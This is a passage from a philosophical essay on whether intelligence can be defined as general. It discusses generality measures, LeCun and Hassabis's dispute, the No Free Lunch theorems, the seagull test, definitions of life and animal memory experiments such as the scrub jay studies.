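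One of the data sets came from the 2011 experiment in which Q-learning, a basic learning program, tied with human volunteers. At similar capability, Q-learning was more general than the people, meaning that it was more consistent on easy problems within that test. The measure of generality covers only the tasks in the test, so this result doesn't imply that Q-learning's table of expected rewards has a broader mind than a human being.

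### Whether the choice of tasks still matters

The measure does not depend on a population as long as the difficulties come from the tasks themselves. For some data sets, including the orangutans', Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from other subjects' results, so in those cases the measure still depends on a population.

Someone still has to choose the tasks. If a test contains only chess puzzles, a chess program that solves every puzzle up to a certain difficulty and none above it gets infinite generality. If the test also includes tasks from cookery and law, the program fails easy ones and its generality drops. The measure can therefore expose a specialist only when the test includes tasks outside its speciality. However, it gives a clear meaning to "general within this range of tasks", which suits nested definitions because the range can widen or narrow without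 changing the formula.

The measure also adds a choice, the scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They compared the programs on two scales of difficulty, using the same flowers and the same answers both times. The first scale rates a flower by how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to another species. On that scale, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. The second scale rates a flower by how many yes-or-no questions it takes to classify it, and on that scale a different type of program, a support vector machine, was the most general.

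Differences between species make this harder. Catching a moth in the dark by its echo is easy for a bat and nearly impossible for an unaided person, while the reverse is true of recognising a face in a photograph. On a scale based on human performance, the bat would solve some very hard tasks, fail many easy ones and look like a specialist, as a person would on a scale based on bat performance.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope for a universal scale based on the resources that a task requires. For the letter series, they used Levin's measure, which combines program length and running time, and it predicted fairly well which series people would find hard. But program length depends on the choice of reference machine, which also determines the rankings in Legg and Hutter's theory. If the machine had echolocation built in, the program for catching a moth would be short, and the task would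 count as easy.

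## The view that no intelligence is general

Evolution equipped bats to catch moths in the dark and people to recognise faces. Perhaps every mind is good only at the tasks it is equipped for. If so, no intelligence is general, and the term "broad intelligence" describes nothing. Some critics go further and argue that "intelligence" is only a label that humans give to traits they value in one another. If they are right, no general concept covers human, animal and machine intelligence.

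### The circularity charge

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argued for specialisation in February 2026. They say people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and humans can specialise in almost anything, including medicine, plumbing and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of it.

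In their view, evolution made humans very good at what survival required and left them poor at most other things. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that are not hard to write beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Many animals can echolocate, which humans cannot do at a high level. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. LeCun made a similar point in a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, remarking that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine.

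The circularity charge is fair against definitions that use the human range as their standard, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, but it doesn't apply to a definition that leaves humans out. If broad intelligence is the ability to learn many subjects that neither evolution nor programming has prepared the learner for, the definition alone doesn't settle whether humans have it. The evidence suggests that they do, since people learn organic chemistry, contract law and chess.

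Carlsen's defeats by chess programs show the limits of his skill at one game, but generality is about the range of tasks a person can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that they mean adapting "at a high level", and measuring a range does require deciding how well a task has to be done. But if the best machine sets that level, the human range shrinks whenever someone writes a better program, even though people learn as well as before. Echolocation depends partly on having the right organs. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though much less precisely than bats. Humans surely have some blind spots, but the argument doesn't show how many. People discovered that bats echolocate even though most of the calls are too high for us to hear.

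### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s which they take to show that no single learning method works best for every problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Every morning someone predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty or not, knowing only how it was on previous days. Three days have eight possible histories. A prediction method needs an answer for each of seven situations (one before the first bowl, two before the second and four before the third), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

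The table compares two of them. Both predict a tasty bowl on the first day. After that, one predicts that each bowl will be like the previous one, and the other predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
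| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Each method, like the other 126, makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. Whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining histories continue with a tasty bowl and half with a bad one, so every prediction is right in half of them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version for sorting things into classes. Suppose there are c classes and every way of assigning things to them is equally likely. Then any method gets, on average, a fraction

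(c − 1)/c

of the unseen cases wrong, no matter how many examples it has studied. With ten classes, that is 90%.

These results depend on giving every possible problem the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this assumption, and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't need it, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any learner could, but leaves open whether one learner could do well on all the problems that people, octopuses or aliens will ever meet.

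### Problems in a structured world

Suppose the quality of the oatmeal changes at most once in three days, which rules out the histories TNT and NTN. Over the other six, "same as yesterday" makes 7 errors and "opposite of yesterday" makes 11, so even a little structure in the world breaks the tie. Lattimore and Hutter point out that after a thousand years of blue skies, weighting all histories equally would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

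A similar theorem applies to search problems, such as finding the lowest point in a landscape. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that if all the landscapes in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only when the set contains every rearrangement of each landscape's heights. With four places and two possible heights, there are 16 landscapes, which can form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of those sets meet this condition. A set that contains only gentle slopes does not meet it, because some rearrangements of the heights would create cliffs.

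David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, never meant to recommend equal weights. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he warns that unequal weights don't justify any particular method either. A method has to fit the world's actual structure. If the cook alternated between good and bad bowls, "opposite of yesterday" would be the better method.

There is some evidence of such a fit. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that random data are almost impossible to compress. At most about one random string in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself, while real data sets usually compress far more than that. The researchers also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision.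 The networks learned from the tables even though the tables had no spatial structure, and a mathematical guarantee based on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of their accuracy. Even untrained language models with random parameters gave higher probabilities to simpler number sequences.

A learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on many unrelated problems if real problems tend to be simple. The experiments suggest that the theorem gives little reason to think broad intelligence is impossible in our world, though they don't show that a single learner could handle everything we care about. Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids weighting all environments equally, since it favours simple ones.

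### Whether specialists win

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This assumes that the system learns each task separately. A child who has learned to count can count sheep, coins or days without learning a separate skill for each. Goldfeder and colleagues also hope that machines will acquire generic knowledge and internal models of the world that help with many tasks. Acquiring these would be pointless if tasks had nothing in common.

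Those who hold this view have a stronger case when they argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did well partly because its designers concentrated on that one problem. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. In a 2026 conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he mentioned a hope for more generic ones.

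Losing to specialists doesn't make a system less general. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist but treats a wider range of conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues also count it as specialisation when a model sends different questions to different parts of itself, but this doesn't make the whole model less general, just as having departments doesn't make a general hospital less general.

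### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

LeCun had called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast before the paper appeared. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from, but he claimed that human brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation with enough time and memory. LeCun had said that humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis thought it more remarkable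 that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that humans are neither general nor universal in these senses. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible rules that give a yes-or-no answer based on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

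Both standards are hard to use in a definition. A laptop could also run any program if it had enough time and memory, but it can't discover those programs for itself, so being an approximate Turing machine doesn't make something a general learner. No physical system could learn more than a tiny fraction of all possible rules, so a standard that requires more excludes everything and can't distinguish people from bees. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more useful than his argument from Turing machines, because it concerns what brains have done with limited time and memory.

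### A dispute about the word "general"

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the relevant facts, including that finite systems have to specialise somewhat, that machines play better chess than people, and that people can learn a great many things. Humans are general if the word means able to learn a much wider range of things than most other systems can, but nothing is general if it means able to do everything. LeCun objects partly to the term itself. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

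Goldfeder and colleagues expected the objection that this is mere semantics. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that believing humans are general has led researchers to try to copy them, which is too narrow a goal. That may well be true, but it is a reason to choose a different goal and doesn't show that humans lack breadth.

Some factual questions remain, such as how much structure different problems share and how much performance a system loses by covering more of them. Researchers could study the second question by giving a generalist and several specialists the same total resources. If the generalist did much worse, LeCun would have a good case for building specialists, but the generalist would still have the wider range.

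### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to describe something achievable, to be consistent and to allow progress to be measured. They think Legg and Hutter's definition describes something unachievable and Hendrycks and colleagues' is inconsistent. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Goldfeder and colleagues say progress towards this can't be measured because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tasks. All three requirements are sensible for a research goal, but a definition doesn't have to describe something achievable. Physicists can define a perpetual motion machine, and the definition helps them explain why nobody can build one.

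Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

The replacement, SAI, still uses humans as its measure. Human abilities determine the minimum range of tasks, and human performance determines the level the system has to exceed. Humans probably also decide which other tasks count, since the paper refers at one point to "human utility". It doesn't define utility but mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria. Aliens who could learn everything we can, but never became better than us at the violin, would not have SAI, and neither does humanity. Using humans as the measure is acceptable in a goal for engineers, and Goldfeder and colleagues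 don't claim that SAI is general, but it means SAI can't serve as the general concept for all kinds of intelligence.

SAI also requires a great deal of breadth, and many people would call a system general if it could learn to beat people at everything they do. Measuring how fast a system learns can't replace measuring its range. If one system learns any board game in a minute but can't learn anything else, and another learns any trade in a year, we can't tell from speed alone which is more adaptable. A system could also learn quickly only because earlier training gave it a head start, which Chollet's measure accounts for but a simple measure of speed does not.

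LeCun has since described intelligence without mentioning humans. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he thinks real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. That description could serve as a general concept of intelligence, with SAI as a narrower kind defined by comparison with humans.

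### Intelligence as a human label

In *What is intelligent life?*, an Aeon essay, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam question whether there is any such general concept. They argue that "intelligence" is a label for a bundle of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as tool use, planning, communication and symbolic thinking. Having a word for something doesn't guarantee that it exists. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they believed was in everything that burns, but there was no such substance.

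Desmond and Haslam also explain why we see this bundle of abilities as one thing. Our ancestors benefited from noticing who could solve problems. Someone who saw how a neighbour survived an encounter with a leopard could copy the method, whether it was a pointed stick, a covered pit or a shouted warning. These solutions require different abilities, but it was useful to notice all of them. In humans the abilities also develop together, so a person who speaks fluently can probably also plan a meal. We then expect the same package in other species. When a sea otter uses a tool, we may assume that it can also count or recognise itself in a mirror, although tool use doesn't imply either ability.

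Surprise is central to Desmond and Haslam's account. They argue that we see intelligence when someone solves a problem in a way we didn't expect, and that we often withdraw the label once we understand how the solution works. Chess seemed to require intelligence until machines became good at it. People find it clever when California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but not when the squirrels freeze in front of cars, although freezing usually protects them from predators. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which exists only for someone standing in the right place, and conclude that it depends on the observer.

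They are probably right about how people often use the word. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes the same bias in animal research, where scientists compare animals with human children or choose tasks that suit human strengths, such as hand-eye coordination. But we can replace a word's biased ordinary use with a better concept, as zoologists did with "fish". The argument would rule out a general definition only if removing the human preferences left nothing to define.

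One of Desmond and Haslam's own examples suggests that something does remain. *Portia* jumping spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when they lose sight of the prey. Desmond and Haslam point out that this discovery surprised people but didn't change what the spiders had been doing all along, so observers had been wrong about what the spiders could do. One could count the layouts in which a spider reaches its prey, and the number wouldn't depend on how surprised anyone was. An animal that learns to run from cars and freeze for predators also copes with more situations than the squirrel does with its two behaviours.

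We can sometimes compare such ranges without deciding which tasks are valuable. If one learner can master everything another can and more, it is broader however we weight the tasks. Suppose two learners predict whether each bowl of oatmeal will be tasty or bad, this time indefinitely. Each has a list of rules and uses the first rule that fits every bowl so far. If none fits, it predicts a tasty bowl. The first learner's rules are "always tasty", "always bad" and "tasty and bad in turn". The second has the same rules in the same order, followed by "every third bowl is bad". Whenever the first learner eventually stops making mistakes, the second does too, but only the second learns to predict a cook who spoils every third bowl.

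The second learner may make one extra mistake if the additional rule fits at first and then fails, so the example is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorem, which is about how many errors a learner makes, not which patterns it eventually masters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Gordon Belot has proved more general results of this type. In several kinds of prediction problem, for every computable method there is another that does well wherever the first does and in some other situations too, so no computable method is the broadest.

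This reply has limits, because almost every animal can do something that others can't, so one animal's range rarely includes all of another's. Neither a bat's range nor a person's includes the other, for example. To say which is broader, one has to decide how to count or weight the tasks, and that decision can reintroduce human preferences. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. But some comparisons don't need a scale. A thermostat can learn when its owners get up, and a person can learn that and much more, so the person's range is broader no matter who makes the comparison.

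## What one known example can show: flight, life and animal memory

A person has a wider range than a thermostat, but comparing the two doesn't show which human features make that range possible. Humans have language, hands, long childhoods and large brains. Any of these could be essential to broad intelligence, or could just be how one species acquired it. It is hard to tell which when humans are the only agreed case. Philosophers and scientists have had the same difficulty with flight, life and memory.

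### The seagull test

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air because a thrown pebble does that, staying up because clouds and balloons do that too, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both. They give up on a definition and invent a test. They watch a real gull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which.

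Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. Gulls from another island might fail too. The philosophers add that failure proves nothing, so a helicopter is never wrongly classed as unable to fly, but the test is inconclusive for nearly everything that flies. French thinks Turing's imitation game has the same defect, because it detects only intelligence as humans practise it.

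French's reason is that ordinary questions draw on associations people pick up without noticing. An examiner might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well dry leaves serve as a hiding place. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would experience bicycles and crowded corridors differently, and an examiner could identify it by asking enough questions, though nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French expected that only a machine that had lived as people do could give humanlike answers. He underestimated how much a machine can learn from text, since language models have now learned many such associations that way. The parable still holds, because a machine trained on recordings of gulls might pass the seagull test, while a helicopter would still fail it.

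The islanders made some progress before they gave up. They could use pebbles and penguins to show that a trait is not enough for flight, because these have the trait and can't fly. But they couldn't show that a trait is unnecessary, because they had no example of something that flies without it. They suspected that feathers and beaks were superficial, but to prove it they would have needed an animal like a bat, which flies without either.

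We are in a similar position with broad intelligence. Calculators get the right answers and spiders build complex webs without being broadly intelligent, so neither correct answers nor complex behaviour is enough. We have fewer cases that show a trait is unnecessary, though differences among people help a little. Deaf people and blind people show that broad intelligence requires neither hearing nor sight. But all people have brains made of neurons and share the same evolutionary past, so differences among them can't show whether those are necessary.

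### Aircraft, submarines and the theory of flight

People who want to build intelligent machines often point to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping. Aircraft show that a capacity can exist in a very different form from the one people first observed, but they don't show that intelligence can.

We know that gulls and jets do the same thing because aerodynamics describes it without mentioning birds. A moving wing pushes air downwards, and the air pushes the wing up with a force of

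L = ½ρv²SC.

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wings, and C a number set by the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight this force must equal the flyer's weight. A one-kilogram gull with 0.2 square metres of wing, flying at 10 metres a second, needs a C of about 0.8. A loaded Boeing 747 cruising at 250 metres a second needs about 0.5. The theory also explains why the islanders were right to set balloons apart, since a balloon stays up because it is lighter than the air it displaces and needs no lift from wings.

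One formula for lift covers both the bird and the jet, and fixing its values gives the narrower kinds, as the fourth nesting condition requires. No theory of intelligence is as widely accepted. Legg and Hutter's formula has the right form, but its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine, whereas lift doesn't depend on any comparable choice. Until there is such a theory, the success of aircraft is a reason to look for one, but we can't use it to identify which human traits are as inessential to intelligence as feathers are to flight.

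The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) wrote in *The threats to computing science* that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He made the remark in passing, while complaining that the founders of computing had confused people about what their subject was. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no physical difference explains why they extended one verb and not the other. Russian uses the same verb for swimmers and ships. Someone who already knows how fast, how deep and how far a submarine can go would learn nothing more about it by asking whether it swims.

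Some disputes about intelligence, including part of the one between LeCun and Hassabis over "general", are just about words, like the question of whether submarines swim. But the submarine question is just about words because we already know how submarines move. Whether a machine could learn an unfamiliar trade is a question of fact, whatever people call the ability.

### Life on Earth and water before chemistry

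Biologists also have only one example of life, since all known life probably descends from a common ancestor. *Defining 'Life'* (Cleland and Chyba, 2002) argues that this makes it too early to define life.

Cleland and Chyba begin with the problems with existing definitions of life. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. A popular alternative describes life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". Mules are alive but sterile, so a mule can't undergo Darwinian evolution. One can reply that mules are living things without being "life", but Cleland and Chyba want a better reason for that distinction than rescuing the definition.

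Cleland and Chyba compare defining life with trying to define water before anyone knew about molecules. People could list the properties they noticed, such as being wet, clear, tasteless and good for thirst, but their lists would differ and some other liquid might fit them. Arguing about which properties were essential could not settle the question. Once chemists had a theory of molecules, they could identify water as H₂O, which covered ice and steam as well. Cleland and Chyba regard that as a discovery about water, not a better analysis of the word. The word "bachelor" is different because human conventions alone decide who is one. If life is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of our conventions, then we need a theory of living systems before we can say what life is. They admit that life may not be a natural kind, in which case its definition will always be a matter of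 choice.

A premature definition can do practical harm. In 1976, the two Viking landers looked for life on Mars. The head of the biology team said that one experiment's result, on its own, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that there was no life in the soil. They treated that instrument as a test for life, though it wasn't designed as one, only because they assumed that life requires detectable organic molecules. Later work suggested that the instrument could have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil, so its result was only weak evidence against life there.

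Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017), in *What are definitions of life good for?*, think this criticism sets too high a standard for definitions. Sorting the living from the non-living is only one of their uses. Some definitions help chemists, geologists and astronomers talk to one another, and others guide the search for signs of life on distant planets. Knuuttila and Loettgers also see a double bind in Cleland's position, because she tells scientists to replace definitions with a theory but doubts that they can build a general theory from one example.

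Both sides have a point. Nobody can search for life or intelligence without some idea of what to look for, but there is a danger of forgetting that the idea is provisional. Carnap's view of definitions allows for provisional ones, because people can replace an explication when they learn more.

### Octopuses as a second example

Intelligence in the wide sense is easier to generalise about than life, because it seems to have evolved more than once. According to *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023), the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 600 million years ago and probably resembled a small flattened worm. Large nervous systems and complex behaviour then developed separately in the two lines. Hoffmann quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that meeting an octopus is probably the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien.

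Octopuses can help show which human traits intelligence doesn't require, much as a bat would help the islanders understand flight. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. It lives mainly alone, gets little or no care from its parents, and usually dies within five years. Biologists have often linked intelligence to social life or a long lifespan, but octopuses suggest that an animal can learn a good deal without either. However, octopuses and people both have neurons and both evolved on Earth, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence requires neurons or evolution on Earth.

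Octopuses are also not an agreed case of broad intelligence, so they are weaker evidence of what breadth requires. If Chen and his co-authors are right that some machines are already generally intelligent, those machines would be a second case and would show that breadth requires neither a childhood nor a living body. But current models learned largely from human writing, so they are hardly an independent example, and a trait they share with people might come from that writing.

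### Wang's argument from aliens

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang observes that people understand the phrase "alien intelligence" and don't find it contradictory. Aliens would have evolved differently in a different environment, so we have no reason to expect them to behave like humans or to have the same skills. Wang finds the idea of giving an alien the Turing Test ridiculous. If aliens could still be intelligent, any definition that requires humanlike behaviour or human problem-solving skills is wrong, whether or not aliens exist.

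This is a good argument against human-based definitions of intelligence in general, though it doesn't affect definitions of human-level AI. It is less reliable for deciding which traits are essential, because people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible. Until the late eighteenth century, for example, most chemists thought water was an element, so they could easily imagine water with no chemical parts, even though such water is impossible. Similarly, a story about a brilliant alien with no memory doesn't show that such an alien could exist. Wang's argument is safest for traits that nobody thinks contribute to intelligence, such as a human sense of humour.

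Wang concludes that we should check whether an alien can adapt to a new environment, as his definition requires. But an alien could also satisfy Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about success in many environments. The argument therefore rules out some definitions but gives no reason to prefer any one of the rest.

### What, where and when in scrub jays

Memory researchers have tried to separate a capacity from its human form. Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past, such as yesterday's lunch, while semantic memory is memory for facts. The psychologist Endel Tulving first defined episodic memory as storing what happened in a unique episode, and where and when it happened. He later added that the person consciously re-experiences the event, as *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* explains.

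Adding this requirement made the capacity almost impossible to study in animals. People can describe re-experiencing an event, but researchers have no agreed sign of consciousness in animals that can't talk, according to *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* (2024). *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021) calls the requirement an "intractable barrier".

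Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, returned to Tulving's first definition of episodic memory. Scrub jays hide food for later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but the worms rot much sooner. In each trial, a bird hid one food in one side of a tray of sand and, 120 hours later, hid the other food in the other side. Four hours later it could search the tray, so the worms were 4 or 124 hours old. During training, one group of birds learned that old worms were rotten. A second group always found fresh worms, because the researchers replaced the old ones. A third group found that old worms had disappeared, as if another bird had stolen them. For the final tests, the researchers removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not rely on sight or smell.

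The table gives the share of birds that searched the worm side first.

| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms 4 hours old | Worms 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

The groups were small, and the first row comes from only five birds. Still, the second row makes it unlikely that the birds forgot worms faster than peanuts. The "when" is the most important part of the result because, as *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) points out, simple association can explain memory for what and where. For example, a rat can learn to press the left lever for water and the right one for food.

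Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" because no behavioural task can show what remembering feels like to a bird. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) sets out the later criteria, which require the animal to recall what, where and when, to hold them together as one memory, and to use that memory flexibly. Flexibility matters because a jay hiding a worm can't know how long it will be away. When it returns, it has to work out whether the worm is still worth digging up.

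Other researchers have since used the same approach with rats, apes and cuttlefish. Species more closely related to humans did not consistently do better. Cuttlefish passed even in old age, while the chimpanzees in one study failed, finding their rewards by associating them with locations.

### What critics say the jay experiments lost

For anyone who thinks re-experiencing is essential to episodic memory, the new criteria leave out what they were supposed to detect. Most people know where and when they were born, but nobody remembers being born. Someone may also vividly remember falling out of a tree as a child and have no idea what year it was. Knowing what happened, where and when is therefore neither enough for human episodic memory nor strictly necessary. Critics also object that the criteria describe what an animal can do without showing that its memory works as ours does, which was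 the comparison that made the research interesting.

Some critics also proposed a simpler explanation, that the jays' memory of where they put the worms fades with time. To test this, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. Birds that had forgotten where the worms were should search all four trays, while birds that remembered should switch to the nuts. Only four of the eleven jays finished the experiment. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, only one went to the nut tray first, as expected by chance. Over the whole session, the birds searched the nut tray most after the long delay, but this could also be chance. Only their precise pokes, as opposed to broad sweeps of the beak, changed significantly with the delay. Worsfold and colleagues see the results as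 support for the earlier findings, but with only four birds the support is weak, especially for memory of when they hid the food.

Dropping conscious experience from the definition was probably worthwhile by Carnap's criteria. The new concept is less similar to the old one, but it has led to experiments on many species. Those experiments are not evidence that jays relive the past. Only humans can report reliving it, so nobody knows whether reliving is essential to this kind of memory or just accompanies it in us. The islanders likewise couldn't tell whether feathers are essential to flight or just accompany it in birds.

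### Anthropofabulation

People debating jays' memory assume they know what human memory is like. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, argues that people often overrate it. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for combining two errors: setting the requirement for a mental capacity at the human level, and exaggerating what humans do. Sceptics require animals to replay past events in their minds, but much of human remembering is reconstruction, and people sincerely report remembering things that never happened.

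Buckner's main example is theory of mind. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics say that an animal has it only if it can represent others' mental states and reason about them in all sorts of situations. Povinelli also accepts that people don't do this in most everyday dealings with one another. Buckner marks typical human performance with one plus sign and the highest human performance with two. A definition with two plus signs explains little, because it doesn't even apply to most of what people do.

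As a remedy, Buckner recommends a rule from David Hume. When people and animals seem to share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both, and reject any explanation too refined for children and ordinary adults. How many animals pass then depends on the age of the people they are compared with. Many will pass if the standard is a six-month-old, but none will if it is a twenty-year-old. Buckner suggests using children too young to have had much of the learning and culture that researchers can't reproduce for animals, but he concedes that the right age depends on the capacity being tested.

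Definitions of AGI can make the same mistake. Few graduates could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, and nobody has "all human cognitive capabilities", as Walsh put it. Two plus signs are fine in a definition of superhuman or expert performance, and are a problem only when someone treats that level as the minimum for real intelligence.

### A fairer test for chimpanzees

Buckner also wants fairer experiments. Researchers have often compared captive apes with free-living people. Children usually interact with their own species, sometimes with a parent nearby, while apes have to interact with humans.

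Theory of mind is again a good example. In experiments from the 1990s, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from people, some of whom could not see them. The chimpanzees often begged from those who couldn't, as if they didn't understand seeing. Other researchers then tested chimpanzees in competition over food, a situation that suits them better. When some of the food was hidden from a dominant rival's view, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for it. According to Buckner, both sides now accept that chimpanzees have some success in competitive tests and mostly fail cooperative ones. The sceptics reply that the animals may only be following cues such as where a rival is facing. The new tests therefore produced a different result but didn't settle what counts as theory of mind.

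*Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2025) explains that the work on jays succeeded for a similar reason. Clayton and Dickinson tested memory in a situation where it is useful to the bird. Octopuses may also need tests that matter to them. Hoffmann reports that they are rather slow to learn tasks with mazes and jars in the laboratory, but that some worked out within minutes that they could put out bright lights by squirting water at them. They may have been slow in the mazes because the mazes didn't interest them much.

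When researchers fit tests to each species, they can't directly compare a score for digging up worms with a score for outwitting a rival. They need a general definition of intelligence to say what the tests have in common.

### Human capacities as a starting point

Researchers often disagree about whether animals have some human capacity, even when they are looking at the same evidence. The philosopher Ali Boyle, in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2024), suggests treating this as a question about natural kinds. Researchers would ask whether a jay's memory belongs to the same kind as ours, rather than whether it meets every condition in a description of human memory.

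The human capacity then serves as a sample, much as a glass of water did for early chemists. They could start from its being wet and clear without requiring those features of all water, including steam. Philosophers use the term "investigative kind" for a group of things that researchers provisionally treat as belonging together while they find out what, if anything, unites them. On this approach, re-experiencing is a clue to what episodic memory is, and an animal might have episodic memory without it. Boyle (2020) also argues that re-experiencing isn't purely private and that some aspects of it could show up in behaviour. If so, researchers could keep it in their description of episodic memory and still test animals for that kind of memory.

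The approach still leaves some choice to researchers. In the summary of a talk, *Don't Ask* (2020), Boyle accepts that researchers' interests help determine what they are classifying. Someone who studies how animals find stored food might group jays with people, while someone who studies consciousness might not. Their disagreement may seem to be about words but come from their different purposes. There is also no rule for how much an animal's memory can differ from ours before it is another kind of memory.

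Researchers applying Boyle's approach to broad intelligence would start from the fact that people can learn organic chemistry and contract law, and ask what makes this possible. They would treat language, hands and long childhoods as clues, any of which could turn out to be inessential. They could then look for the same thing in octopuses, machines or aliens.

Whether something that works differently from us could be intelligent depends on whether intelligence is more like water or more like flight. Water is defined by what it is made of, so a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition would not be water. Flight is defined by what a wing does to the air, whether the wing is made of feathers or aluminium. Suppose an alien could learn everything we can, but by an entirely different internal process. The alien would be intelligent if intelligence is like flight, but might not be if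 it is like water.

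## Whether inner workings belong in the definition

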